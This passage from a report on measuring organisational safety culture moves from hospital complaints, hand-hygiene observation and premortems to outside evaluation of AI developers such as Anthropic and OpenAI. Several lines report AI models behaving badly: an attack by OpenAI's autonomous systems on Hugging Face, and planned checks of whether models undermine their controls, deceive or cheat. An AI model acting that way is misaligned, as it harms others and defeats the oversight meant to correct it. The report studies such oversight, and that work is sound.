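- things that staff failed to do, especially listening to patients who raised concerns

Staff can easily miss these. A nurse on one ward doesn't see a patient waiting months for a referral, and someone who forgets to give a drug has no event to report. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found similar blind spots using the same coding method.

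In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) compared 5,265 complaints made to a large London hospital organisation with 81,077 incident reports by its staff, because complaints alone can't show what staff had missed. In 446 cases, a patient and a member of staff had reported the same event. Patients described major harm or death in 78 of these, but staff had recorded 54 of those 78 as low harm, no harm or a near miss. Patients also mentioned 582 surrounding problems that staff had not reported, while staff reported only 127 that patients had not.

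This doesn't prove the staff were wrong. Some patients described damage that became clear only later, and others blamed a surgeon for what staff considered a normal risk of the operation. Van Dael and colleagues did not try to decide who was right, and capture–recapture would not settle the question either, because patients and staff tend to notice different kinds of event.

Death rates provide a check that doesn't rely on the opinions of staff or patients. *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020) compared 2,017 complaints supplied by 59 English hospital organisations with each organisation's ratio of actual to expected deaths. The ratio tended to be higher where the complaints described more severe clinical problems, with a correlation of 0.27. It was not significantly linked to the number of complaints, patient surveys or the number of incidents that staff reported.

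Staff opinions had some value, because hospitals whose staff rated their care poorly also tended to have more deaths. But a statistical model based on staff ratings and incident reports explained only about 3 percent of the variation between hospitals, and adding the patients' evidence raised this to 18 percent. Both figures allow for the number of measures in the model. With 59 hospitals and several measures to try, some of that improvement could be luck.

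A later study by the same two researchers, *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (Gillespie and Reader, 2022), used software to analyse almost 150,000 online reviews of UK hospitals. According to LSE, the London university where both work, the incidents patients reported online were associated with hospital death rates, while those staff reported were not.

A manager who tracks only the number of complaints will learn very little, because a low number may mean that the hospital is safe or that patients have given up complaining. Somebody has to read the letters, and a shared assumption can affect how that person interprets them.

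Reader and Gillespie found in *The active patient* that 76 percent of 1,857 complaints described a patient or relative raising a safety problem with staff or fixing it themselves. According to the complaints, staff failed to cooperate about 30 percent of the time. One woman repeatedly said that her husband might have a blood clot, but staff insisted it was an infection, and the clot killed him. People who complain are more likely than others to have had such an experience, so the 30 percent figure can't be applied to hospitals generally.

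Staff can also explain a complaint away after they receive it. *The complaint handler's bind* (Gillespie and Reader, 2025) identifies six defensive tactics in hospital staff's replies to online criticism. Staff sent patients to another department, evaded the issue, treated it as a matter of feelings, called the complaint too incomplete to act on, closed the conversation, or arranged a special solution for one patient. The last tactic is the kindest, but it makes every complaint look like an isolated case. Gillespie and Reader think staff often have little choice, because they must answer the criticism but can't change the hospital and can't say so in public.

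An assessment team can avoid some of this by putting aside the replies and sorting a whole year's complaints by stage of care. Van Dael, Reader and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from complaints in healthcare* that systems designed to handle complaints one at a time had made wider learning harder.

Outsiders may provide less information in other industries. A refinery's neighbour can smell a leak but cannot tell that pressure has built up behind a rupture disc.

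### Overdue repairs, waivers and unfinished actions

People also leave evidence of their priorities in the records of their work. In *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations*, Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020) reviewed attempts to measure culture from data that researchers can collect without involving employees. They found 135 indicators in 35 articles, based on sources such as annual reports, emails, employees' online reviews, bonus schemes and company policies. Only 12 had good evidence both that the measurement was sound and that it was related to some outcome. The review covered organisational culture generally, so it doesn't show which indicators predict accidents.

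Indicators based on large amounts of text did better than those based on what organisations do. One difficulty with using actions was that they may not reflect anyone's values, or only those of senior managers. This matters less to a safety assessor than to someone studying culture. An emergency valve that nobody has tested for three years is a hazard, whether the tests were missed because of complacency, a small budget or a lost form.

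For maintenance, the assessor can count the safety-critical jobs that are past their original due date. The original date matters because a job that planners keep postponing may never be overdue by its revised date.

The assessor should look for waivers, or permissions to depart from a rule, that managers keep renewing. The presidential commission on Challenger found that NASA had waived a launch constraint concerning the booster joint for six flights in a row before the accident. Anyone could have counted those waivers without knowing much about O-rings. The people who granted them would probably have defended each one, since they had come to accept O-ring damage as normal, but six in a row is a good reason to ask whether the constraint still restricted launches.

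The time taken to complete safety actions is easy to miscalculate. Suppose an investigation produces 100 actions. Eleven months later, staff have completed 80 of them in an average of 30 days, and the other 20 have been open for 330 days. A manager who averages only the completed actions will report 30 days. If the open ones are included at their present age, the average is:

(80 × 30 + 20 × 330) / 100 = 90 days

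That figure will keep rising until someone finishes the remaining 20, which are probably the difficult ones. According to the CSB, the Texas City refinery had closed only 33 percent of the action items from its process safety investigations by the end of 2004.

Shared assumptions affect these records because people schedule and record only what they think matters. A refinery whose engineers think a tower can't overfill may have no overdue tests of its overfill alarm because nobody scheduled any. Staff can also close an action only on paper when they know managers are watching the numbers. A partial remedy is to pick ten closed actions at random and inspect the equipment.

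### Do doctors wash their hands?

Watching people is the most direct way to find out whether they follow a rule. Hand hygiene in hospitals is a good example because staff know the rule and observers can count the occasions when it applies.

Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) asked 93 doctors and 225 nurses in the surgical and anaesthesiology departments of six German hospitals how often they disinfected their hands at each of the World Health Organization's five moments for hand hygiene. One of these moments is before an aseptic task, such as changing a dressing or preparing an infusion, in which germs could easily get into the patient's body. Observers at the same hospitals recorded what staff did on ward rounds.

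| Moment | Doctors: reported | Doctors: observed | Nurses: reported | Nurses: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an aseptic task | 93% | 32% | 93% | 56% |
| After exposure to body fluids | 98% | 52% | 96% | 63% |
| Before touching a patient | 81% | 57% | 82% | 65% |
| After touching a patient | 88% | 75% | 88% | 74% |
| After touching the patient's surroundings | 71% | 56% | 77% | 67% |

Before aseptic tasks, doctors reported nearly three times the rate that observers recorded. The 95 percent interval for the doctors' estimate ran from about 91 to 96 percent, so their answers were precise but far too high. Observers found that nurses did much better than doctors, but the two groups gave almost identical answers, so comparing their survey scores would not have revealed the problem.

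Lamping and colleagues suggest that people overestimate themselves most on difficult tasks. The table fits this, but the pattern would partly appear anyway, because when all the reported rates are high, the lowest observed rates usually leave the largest gaps. The correlation was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for how large each gap could be, although with only five moments this was a weak test.

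Fewer than a third of those invited answered the survey, and the observers may have watched different people. That could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 60.

The observers who measured the gap belonged to the hospitals' own infection control teams. They worked openly, which probably made the gap look smaller. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared 3,047 matched pairs of openly and secretly observed occasions. Staff cleaned their hands 78 percent of the time when observed openly and 55 percent when observed secretly. Even so, Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, describe open observation as the current gold standard.

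Most of the secret observers were medical students, who can watch a ward without arousing suspicion. National Taiwan University Hospital also used students as secret observers in its year-long hygiene campaign, described in *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013).

Organisations can test their defences against rarer dangers with unannounced drills and covert checks. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners worked for an agency of the same department, so this too was an internal test.

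Good results need more cautious interpretation than bad ones. If a team passes 20 surprise checks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. A team that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Drills can also repeat a shared assumption if the people who write the scenario hold it. For example, a drill based on Japan's design guidelines before Fukushima would have tested the crew on a short blackout, and the crew might have done very well. Asking people from another plant to write the scenario would help, especially if they work in a different industry.

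Covert checks can make staff feel spied on. Managers can reduce this by announcing that checks will happen at some point during the year and by reporting results only for groups.

### Newcomers, leavers and contractors

New employees still remember how things worked somewhere else. An organisation can ask them to write down, in their second week, anything that surprised them, and then show them their notes six months later. Suppose 15 of 20 newcomers are surprised that nobody looks up when an alarm sounds, but only two still find it odd after six months. The other 13 may have learned that the alarm is faulty and harmless, or they may have got used to it. The organisation can ask what changed their minds and check their answers against the alarm records.

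Newcomers need to write their notes early because they soon pick up the group's assumptions. Someone straight out of training may also have no other workplace to compare with, and people from a direct competitor may already share those assumptions.

Leavers know more and have less to lose. They may still want a reference, so it is worth contacting them again some months after they go. Reader and colleagues point out that employees' online reviews can be frank but may over-represent disgruntled people. A leaver's grievance is easier to assess if it includes a detail that can be checked, such as the name of a pump.

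Contractors see many sites in a year, so they can recognise unusual hazards, as some did at Texas City. But they depend on the next contract, and many at BP's refineries did not think they could safely challenge management. The assessor could ask them which precautions other customers insist on, which is less risky for them to answer than what is wrong with this customer.

### Can an insider play the outsider?

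Some organisations appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. This seems better than nothing. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

Groups whose members agree tend to look for information that supports their choice. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that a real dissenter reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed.

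In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions with a real dissenter than with a person playing the part. This was true even when the others knew that the role-player believed the argument. Perhaps people don't feel they have to answer someone who is only doing a job.

When all members share a blind spot about a danger, the organisation has no real dissenter on its staff to promote. It can appoint a member to argue against a plan, but that member will rely on the same beliefs about the danger as everyone else. To get real dissent about the danger, the organisation will probably have to bring in somebody who already disagrees.

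In a premortem, the whole group acts as critic. Before starting a project, members imagine that it has failed disastrously, and each writes down why. This makes it easier to mention a doubt, because everyone has to give one. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiment he cited does not support this, because it examined how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct.

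In a later experiment by Klein and two colleagues, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment didn't show that they had found the plan's real weaknesses. Workers at Texas City could probably have listed many reasons for an explosion, but it is much less certain that any of them would have listed the tower.

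### Deciding in advance what would be bad news

All this evidence still needs interpretation, and people are good at finding an innocent one, as BP's executives did when they took comfort from Texas City's injury rate. The assessment team can make this harder by writing down, before it sees any results, which ones would worry it. An invented plant might write the following in January:

| Check | Bad news if | Likely excuse in December |
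|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical repairs | More than 5 are 90 days past their original date | "We had a lot of breakdowns this year" |
| Surprise leak drill | The crew takes over 4 minutes to shut off the flow | "The night shift was short of people" |
| Newcomers' notes | 3 of 20 mention the same unsafe habit | "They'll understand once they settle in" |
| Closed actions | 2 of 10 turn out to be unfinished | "The paperwork got ahead of the work" |

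Suppose the plant has become more dangerous, but each of six measures still has an independent 30 percent chance of looking good. If managers can choose which measure matters most after seeing the results, they have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of finding at least one that looks good. If they have to choose beforehand, the chance that their chosen measure looks good is 30 percent.

Medicine provides some evidence that choosing the main outcome in advance affects results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after that year, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 found one. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

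Managers can still dispute a result they had agreed to treat as bad, and sometimes they should, because the night shift may really have been short of people. The researchers who surveyed European air traffic staff still judged the questionnaire favourably although one result was far beyond a limit they had set beforehand. But because they had published the limit, any reader could see the problem.

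A limit can also be based on the shared assumption. If everyone at the plant believes that a leak is harmless for the first ten minutes, they will set a limit of ten minutes for the crew to stop it. The team should therefore also write down the reason for each limit and ask someone from outside the plant how long the gas would take to reach the nearest flame.

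## Who examines the safety culture of AI developers today?

AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In autumn 2026 some of them began letting outside assessors work in their offices, but as of early December 2026 nearly all the outside assessors examine models, documents or technical controls. No arrangement the companies have made public is a full assessment of safety culture like those the IAEA carries out at nuclear plants.

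### What the companies publish about themselves

AI developers know how to survey their own staff. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude at work. It conducted 53 interviews and published the results. The study was about how AI was changing their jobs, but the company could use the same methods to find out whether people feel able to delay a release.

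AI companies' main public documents about safety are frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies. The closest thing to a culture survey it reports is xAI's statement that it may ask employees for their views on "important future developments in AI", which would be a survey of forecasts. Companies may well run culture surveys privately, as many large employers do, but outsiders would not see the questions or the answers.

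Companies publish more about how staff can report concerns. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let complaints about that officer reach the board. Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, also promised anonymous reporting.

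Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms of this kind, under which departing employees who criticised the company could have lost shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never enforced the terms, but employees could not have known when they left that it wouldn't.

These promises show that a channel exists, but not whether anyone trusts it. Boeing also had a confidential reporting system, but many of its employees preferred to tell their managers instead. An outsider would learn more from figures such as how many concerns staff raised last year, how many led to a change and how long the average concern stayed open.

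Internal reviews are harder to see from outside. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit in their frameworks. Anthropic has reviewed at least one of its own risk reports internally, and it gave a draft of that review to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is unusually open, but the internal review examined the company's arguments about the risks of AI automating research, which is different from examining how its people handle bad news.

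The study's most worrying result for shared blind spots is that nine of the 12 companies scored zero for commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the others scored at most 10 percent. Most frameworks instead concentrate on a few familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### A culture score and the text behind it

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is a strong risk culture. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on it, and the chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent.

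NVIDIA scored 75 percent, which on the researchers' scale means that a company has addressed a criterion well and in substantial detail. It earned this score because its framework described "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers", interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk, and holding regular safety drills.

Interviews and drills are good ideas, and a company that writes them down has at least thought about them. Outsiders can also hold it to what it wrote. For instance, Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025. Without the earlier document, nobody could have shown that xAI had weakened these commitments.

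But the 75 percent doesn't show that NVIDIA has held a drill, or that anybody acted on what the engineers said in the interviews. Another company could copy the three statements and earn the same score before any of its employees had heard about them. In Schein's terms, the researchers scored espoused values. The auditors at Davis-Besse similarly praised a cleaning job that they had only read about.

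The lower scores also have problems. Anthropic and xAI each got 50 percent for risk culture, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for a possible survey of employees' forecasts. Such training is useful, but it reveals little about whether employees would challenge a colleague who was confident that a model was safe.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether it carries the commitment out well, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall and shared the top score of 90 percent for letting staff speak up. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

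A company can also score badly because it made a commitment in a different document. OpenAI got only 25 percent for speaking up, partly because its framework did not promise to protect people from retaliation. OpenAI does make that promise in a separate published policy on raising concerns.

Other raters use wider evidence and can reach very different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also sends companies a questionnaire for its ratings. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the government institutes and private organisations that tested its o3 model before release. That answer is easy to check because anyone can ask the testers, whereas checking a company's claim that its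 staff felt free to object would require asking the staff.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest official statement about safety culture. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture, and it does name anonymous staff surveys. It gives several examples of signs that a culture is healthy:

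- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can question decisions about serious risks
- people who assess risks have enough independence and no incentive to take excessive ones
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report

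The Code also mentions telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who use it.

This list is sensible, especially the item about acting on reports, because a company could support it with records. But the items are examples of signs, so a company can comply without running a survey. If it does run one, the Code does not require it to use an outsider or publish the results. The suggested questions concern whether staff dare to speak up and whether they know the company's own rules. Staff could answer all of them favourably while sharing a mistaken belief about what their models can do.

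California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on reporting. The largest developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger, update them every month on the company's response, and pass the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. They must also publish their safety frameworks and follow them, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation.

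The law does not require anyone to assess culture, but its reporting rules should create useful records. A director who receives quarterly summaries can see whether the same concern keeps coming back. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers might notice that colleagues routinely switch off a monitoring tool because it slows them down. The people responsible for safety may not know about this habit, and the engineer might not qualify to use the reporting channel, although a company can open its channel to everyone.

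From 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual summary of the reports these employees make to the state. The summary will combine the reports and leave out names, so readers may not learn which company a report was about.

The third set of rules is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

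| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

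None of these items mentions culture. Auditors could examine it, but they will probably look first at technical controls, because only the standards for those have a deadline. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some commitments may also change little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have people who monitor model safety.

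### METR's six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Among other things, they would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models. This is closer to an assessment of the organisation than an ordinary test of a finished model is.

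Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from what they publish but cannot veto their conclusions. This is progress, since a year earlier all 12 companies in the study of safety frameworks had scored zero for commitments not to interfere with outside findings.

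The first test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it did so.

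Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors and could make the race between them more dangerous. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Someone with a different background might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can see it.

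METR also had access to the private version of an August report by Anthropic, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

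The public wording was not false, but it left out the company's own doubt, and "not yet" probably sounds further away to most readers than 1.97. Comparing a company's private writing with its public statements is a good way to learn about its habits, much as aviation inspectors compare procedures with what mechanics do. One sentence in one report is too little to judge a culture by, but an assessor could make the same comparison for every major risk report and check whether the public version is regularly more reassuring.

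The sharpest criticism of the arrangement, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), appeared before it began. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He points out that an accountant with such personal ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

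Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This addresses financial conflicts of interest but not friendships, and people who share an office and a social circle may come to share assumptions. Gyges is also right about the difference in authority. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, while METR works at Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. METR's main protection is that it could tell the public if Anthropic withdrew the invitation.

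METR has already corrected Anthropic's public account of its own speed, so I think it goes too far to say there is no meaningful check on the company. But that correction concerned a number, and nobody has yet published a comparable finding about what happens at Anthropic when a junior researcher disagrees with a senior one.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees, "assess how a company operates" and identify blind spots. It lists Accenture's tasks as evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. An embedded evaluator may therefore notice a good deal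 about the culture, but Anthropic hasn't hired Accenture to study it.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

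| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour by a model during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, and possibly OpenAI's monitoring systems |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

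All four topics concern models or the tests and monitors that OpenAI applies to them. Transluce comes a little closer to examining the organisation, because it will review the quality of OpenAI's own evaluations. If OpenAI's researchers have all overlooked the same kind of deception, Transluce might notice the gap, but it won't examine why they overlooked it.

Outside assessors get access on varying terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including the reasoning they write before answering. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

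OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This restriction would matter a great deal in any study of culture.

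This rule does little harm to claims about a model, which Apollo can often test, but it is much more restrictive for claims about people. Suppose three engineers say that their team has stopped reporting small failures because a manager gets annoyed. Their word may be most of the evidence there is, and the company would have to confirm a criticism of itself. The FAA's expert panel on Boeing relied heavily on this kind of testimony. The rule does keep rumours and half-understood secrets out of a public report, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

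Employees will also find it hard to approach Apollo quietly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager could reasonably decide not to contact them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees do help assessors find their own blind spots, and they can also help find one in the company if at least one of them doesn't share it.

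OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. That may be true for questions about models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

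Apollo and Transluce have not yet reported on their pilots. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs well into that year. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could keep the pilot from reaching a firm answer. If so, readers should not take an inconclusive report as evidence that nothing is wrong.

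### A proposal to audit the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine an AI developer as a whole. They argue that testing a model by itself can mislead, because harm also depends on the company's computers, its security and how it makes decisions. A model can do damage inside the company even if the public never uses it.

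Under the proposal, auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and choose their own criteria instead of only checking claims that the company had selected. Because AI systems change fast, an audit's conclusions would expire when the conditions behind them changed. Automated tools would monitor the parts that change daily, and new releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Auditors would periodically examine slower-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth.

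Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They consider the first the best of current practice and want it as the starting point for all advanced AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly about a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which is different from ruling out an honest mistake that everyone there shares.

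This is the only arrangement discussed here that explicitly includes safety culture in an outside audit, but it is still a proposal, and culture is a small part of it. Auditors would also need a description of a good safety culture to compare a company with. Nuclear assessors have the IAEA's framework, while the closest equivalent for AI is probably the EU Code's short list of examples. If auditors use the industry's best practices instead, they may approve of a weakness that every developer has.

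The proposal includes measures to keep auditors independent. They would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a friendly auditor. Another body would audit them. Several of the people who worked on the paper belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know auditing well, but their organisations could benefit if it became compulsory.

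### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

At Texas City, the consultants found the danger but BP did too little about it, so the value of outside evaluations depends on what happens after the findings are reported. Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and specialist organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

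They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could be a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then searched for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response had to be specific, in proportion to the problem and explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86 percent).

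Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86 percent is the share of findings without a suitable public response, but companies may have fixed many of the problems without saying so. A developer that learns of a way to trick its model into giving dangerous advice has good reason to repair the fault without publicising it. It might also fix a problem without crediting the evaluator, or have found the same problem first. All of these cases would count as no response. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently act on what outsiders find.

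Even so, if a company usually acted on outside warnings and wanted people to know that, it could easily have left a better record. Nuclear operators act on nearly all the issues that the IAEA's reviewers raise, and the agency knows this because someone returns to the plant to check. Casper and colleagues recommend similar formal arrangements for AI, requiring companies to respond to findings and evaluators to check the fixes. An embedded assessor could start by taking 20 of the 154 findings and asking to see what the company did about each one.

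## How far do these methods carry over to AI developers?

An AI developer could survey its staff or interview former employees as easily as a nuclear plant could. But the nuclear industry has dozens of similar plants to compare, accidents to learn from, and competitors that let one another inspect their plants. AI developers have few of these advantages, and their critics disagree about which mistake the staff are likely to share.

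### Borrowing from the nuclear industry

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose requiring makers of high-risk AI to show a regulator that certain risks stay below set limits. Most of the evidence would be technical, but a company might also have to provide evidence of its safety culture or get "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors.

The IAEA's 2016 guidance warns against turning assessment results into a performance index. A pass mark would also give employees a reason to answer favourably if they knew that a low score could block a launch. Requiring developers to provide evidence, but not a score, is easier to defend.

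A year later, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its governance, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development. Their review includes safety culture under governance and cites the IAEA's assessments as an example. Assessors under such a treaty would have the power that METR lacks at Anthropic. But the institute audits that the review describes are tests of models, so the institutes would probably need to hire people who know how to study a workforce.

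In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues warned in *Unsafe at any AUC* against treating culture as something to install. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people consider legitimate, but it doesn't carry them out. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but this works only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

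An assessor should therefore ask both whether people dare to object and what happens after they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that the answer to the second question is unsatisfactory at two leading companies. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A survey could show that everyone at both companies feels free to speak and still miss this problem.

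### Asking staff and leavers

A staff survey needs honest answers from a large share of the workforce. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has tried to run one from outside the companies. AIWI and Coventry University invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns.

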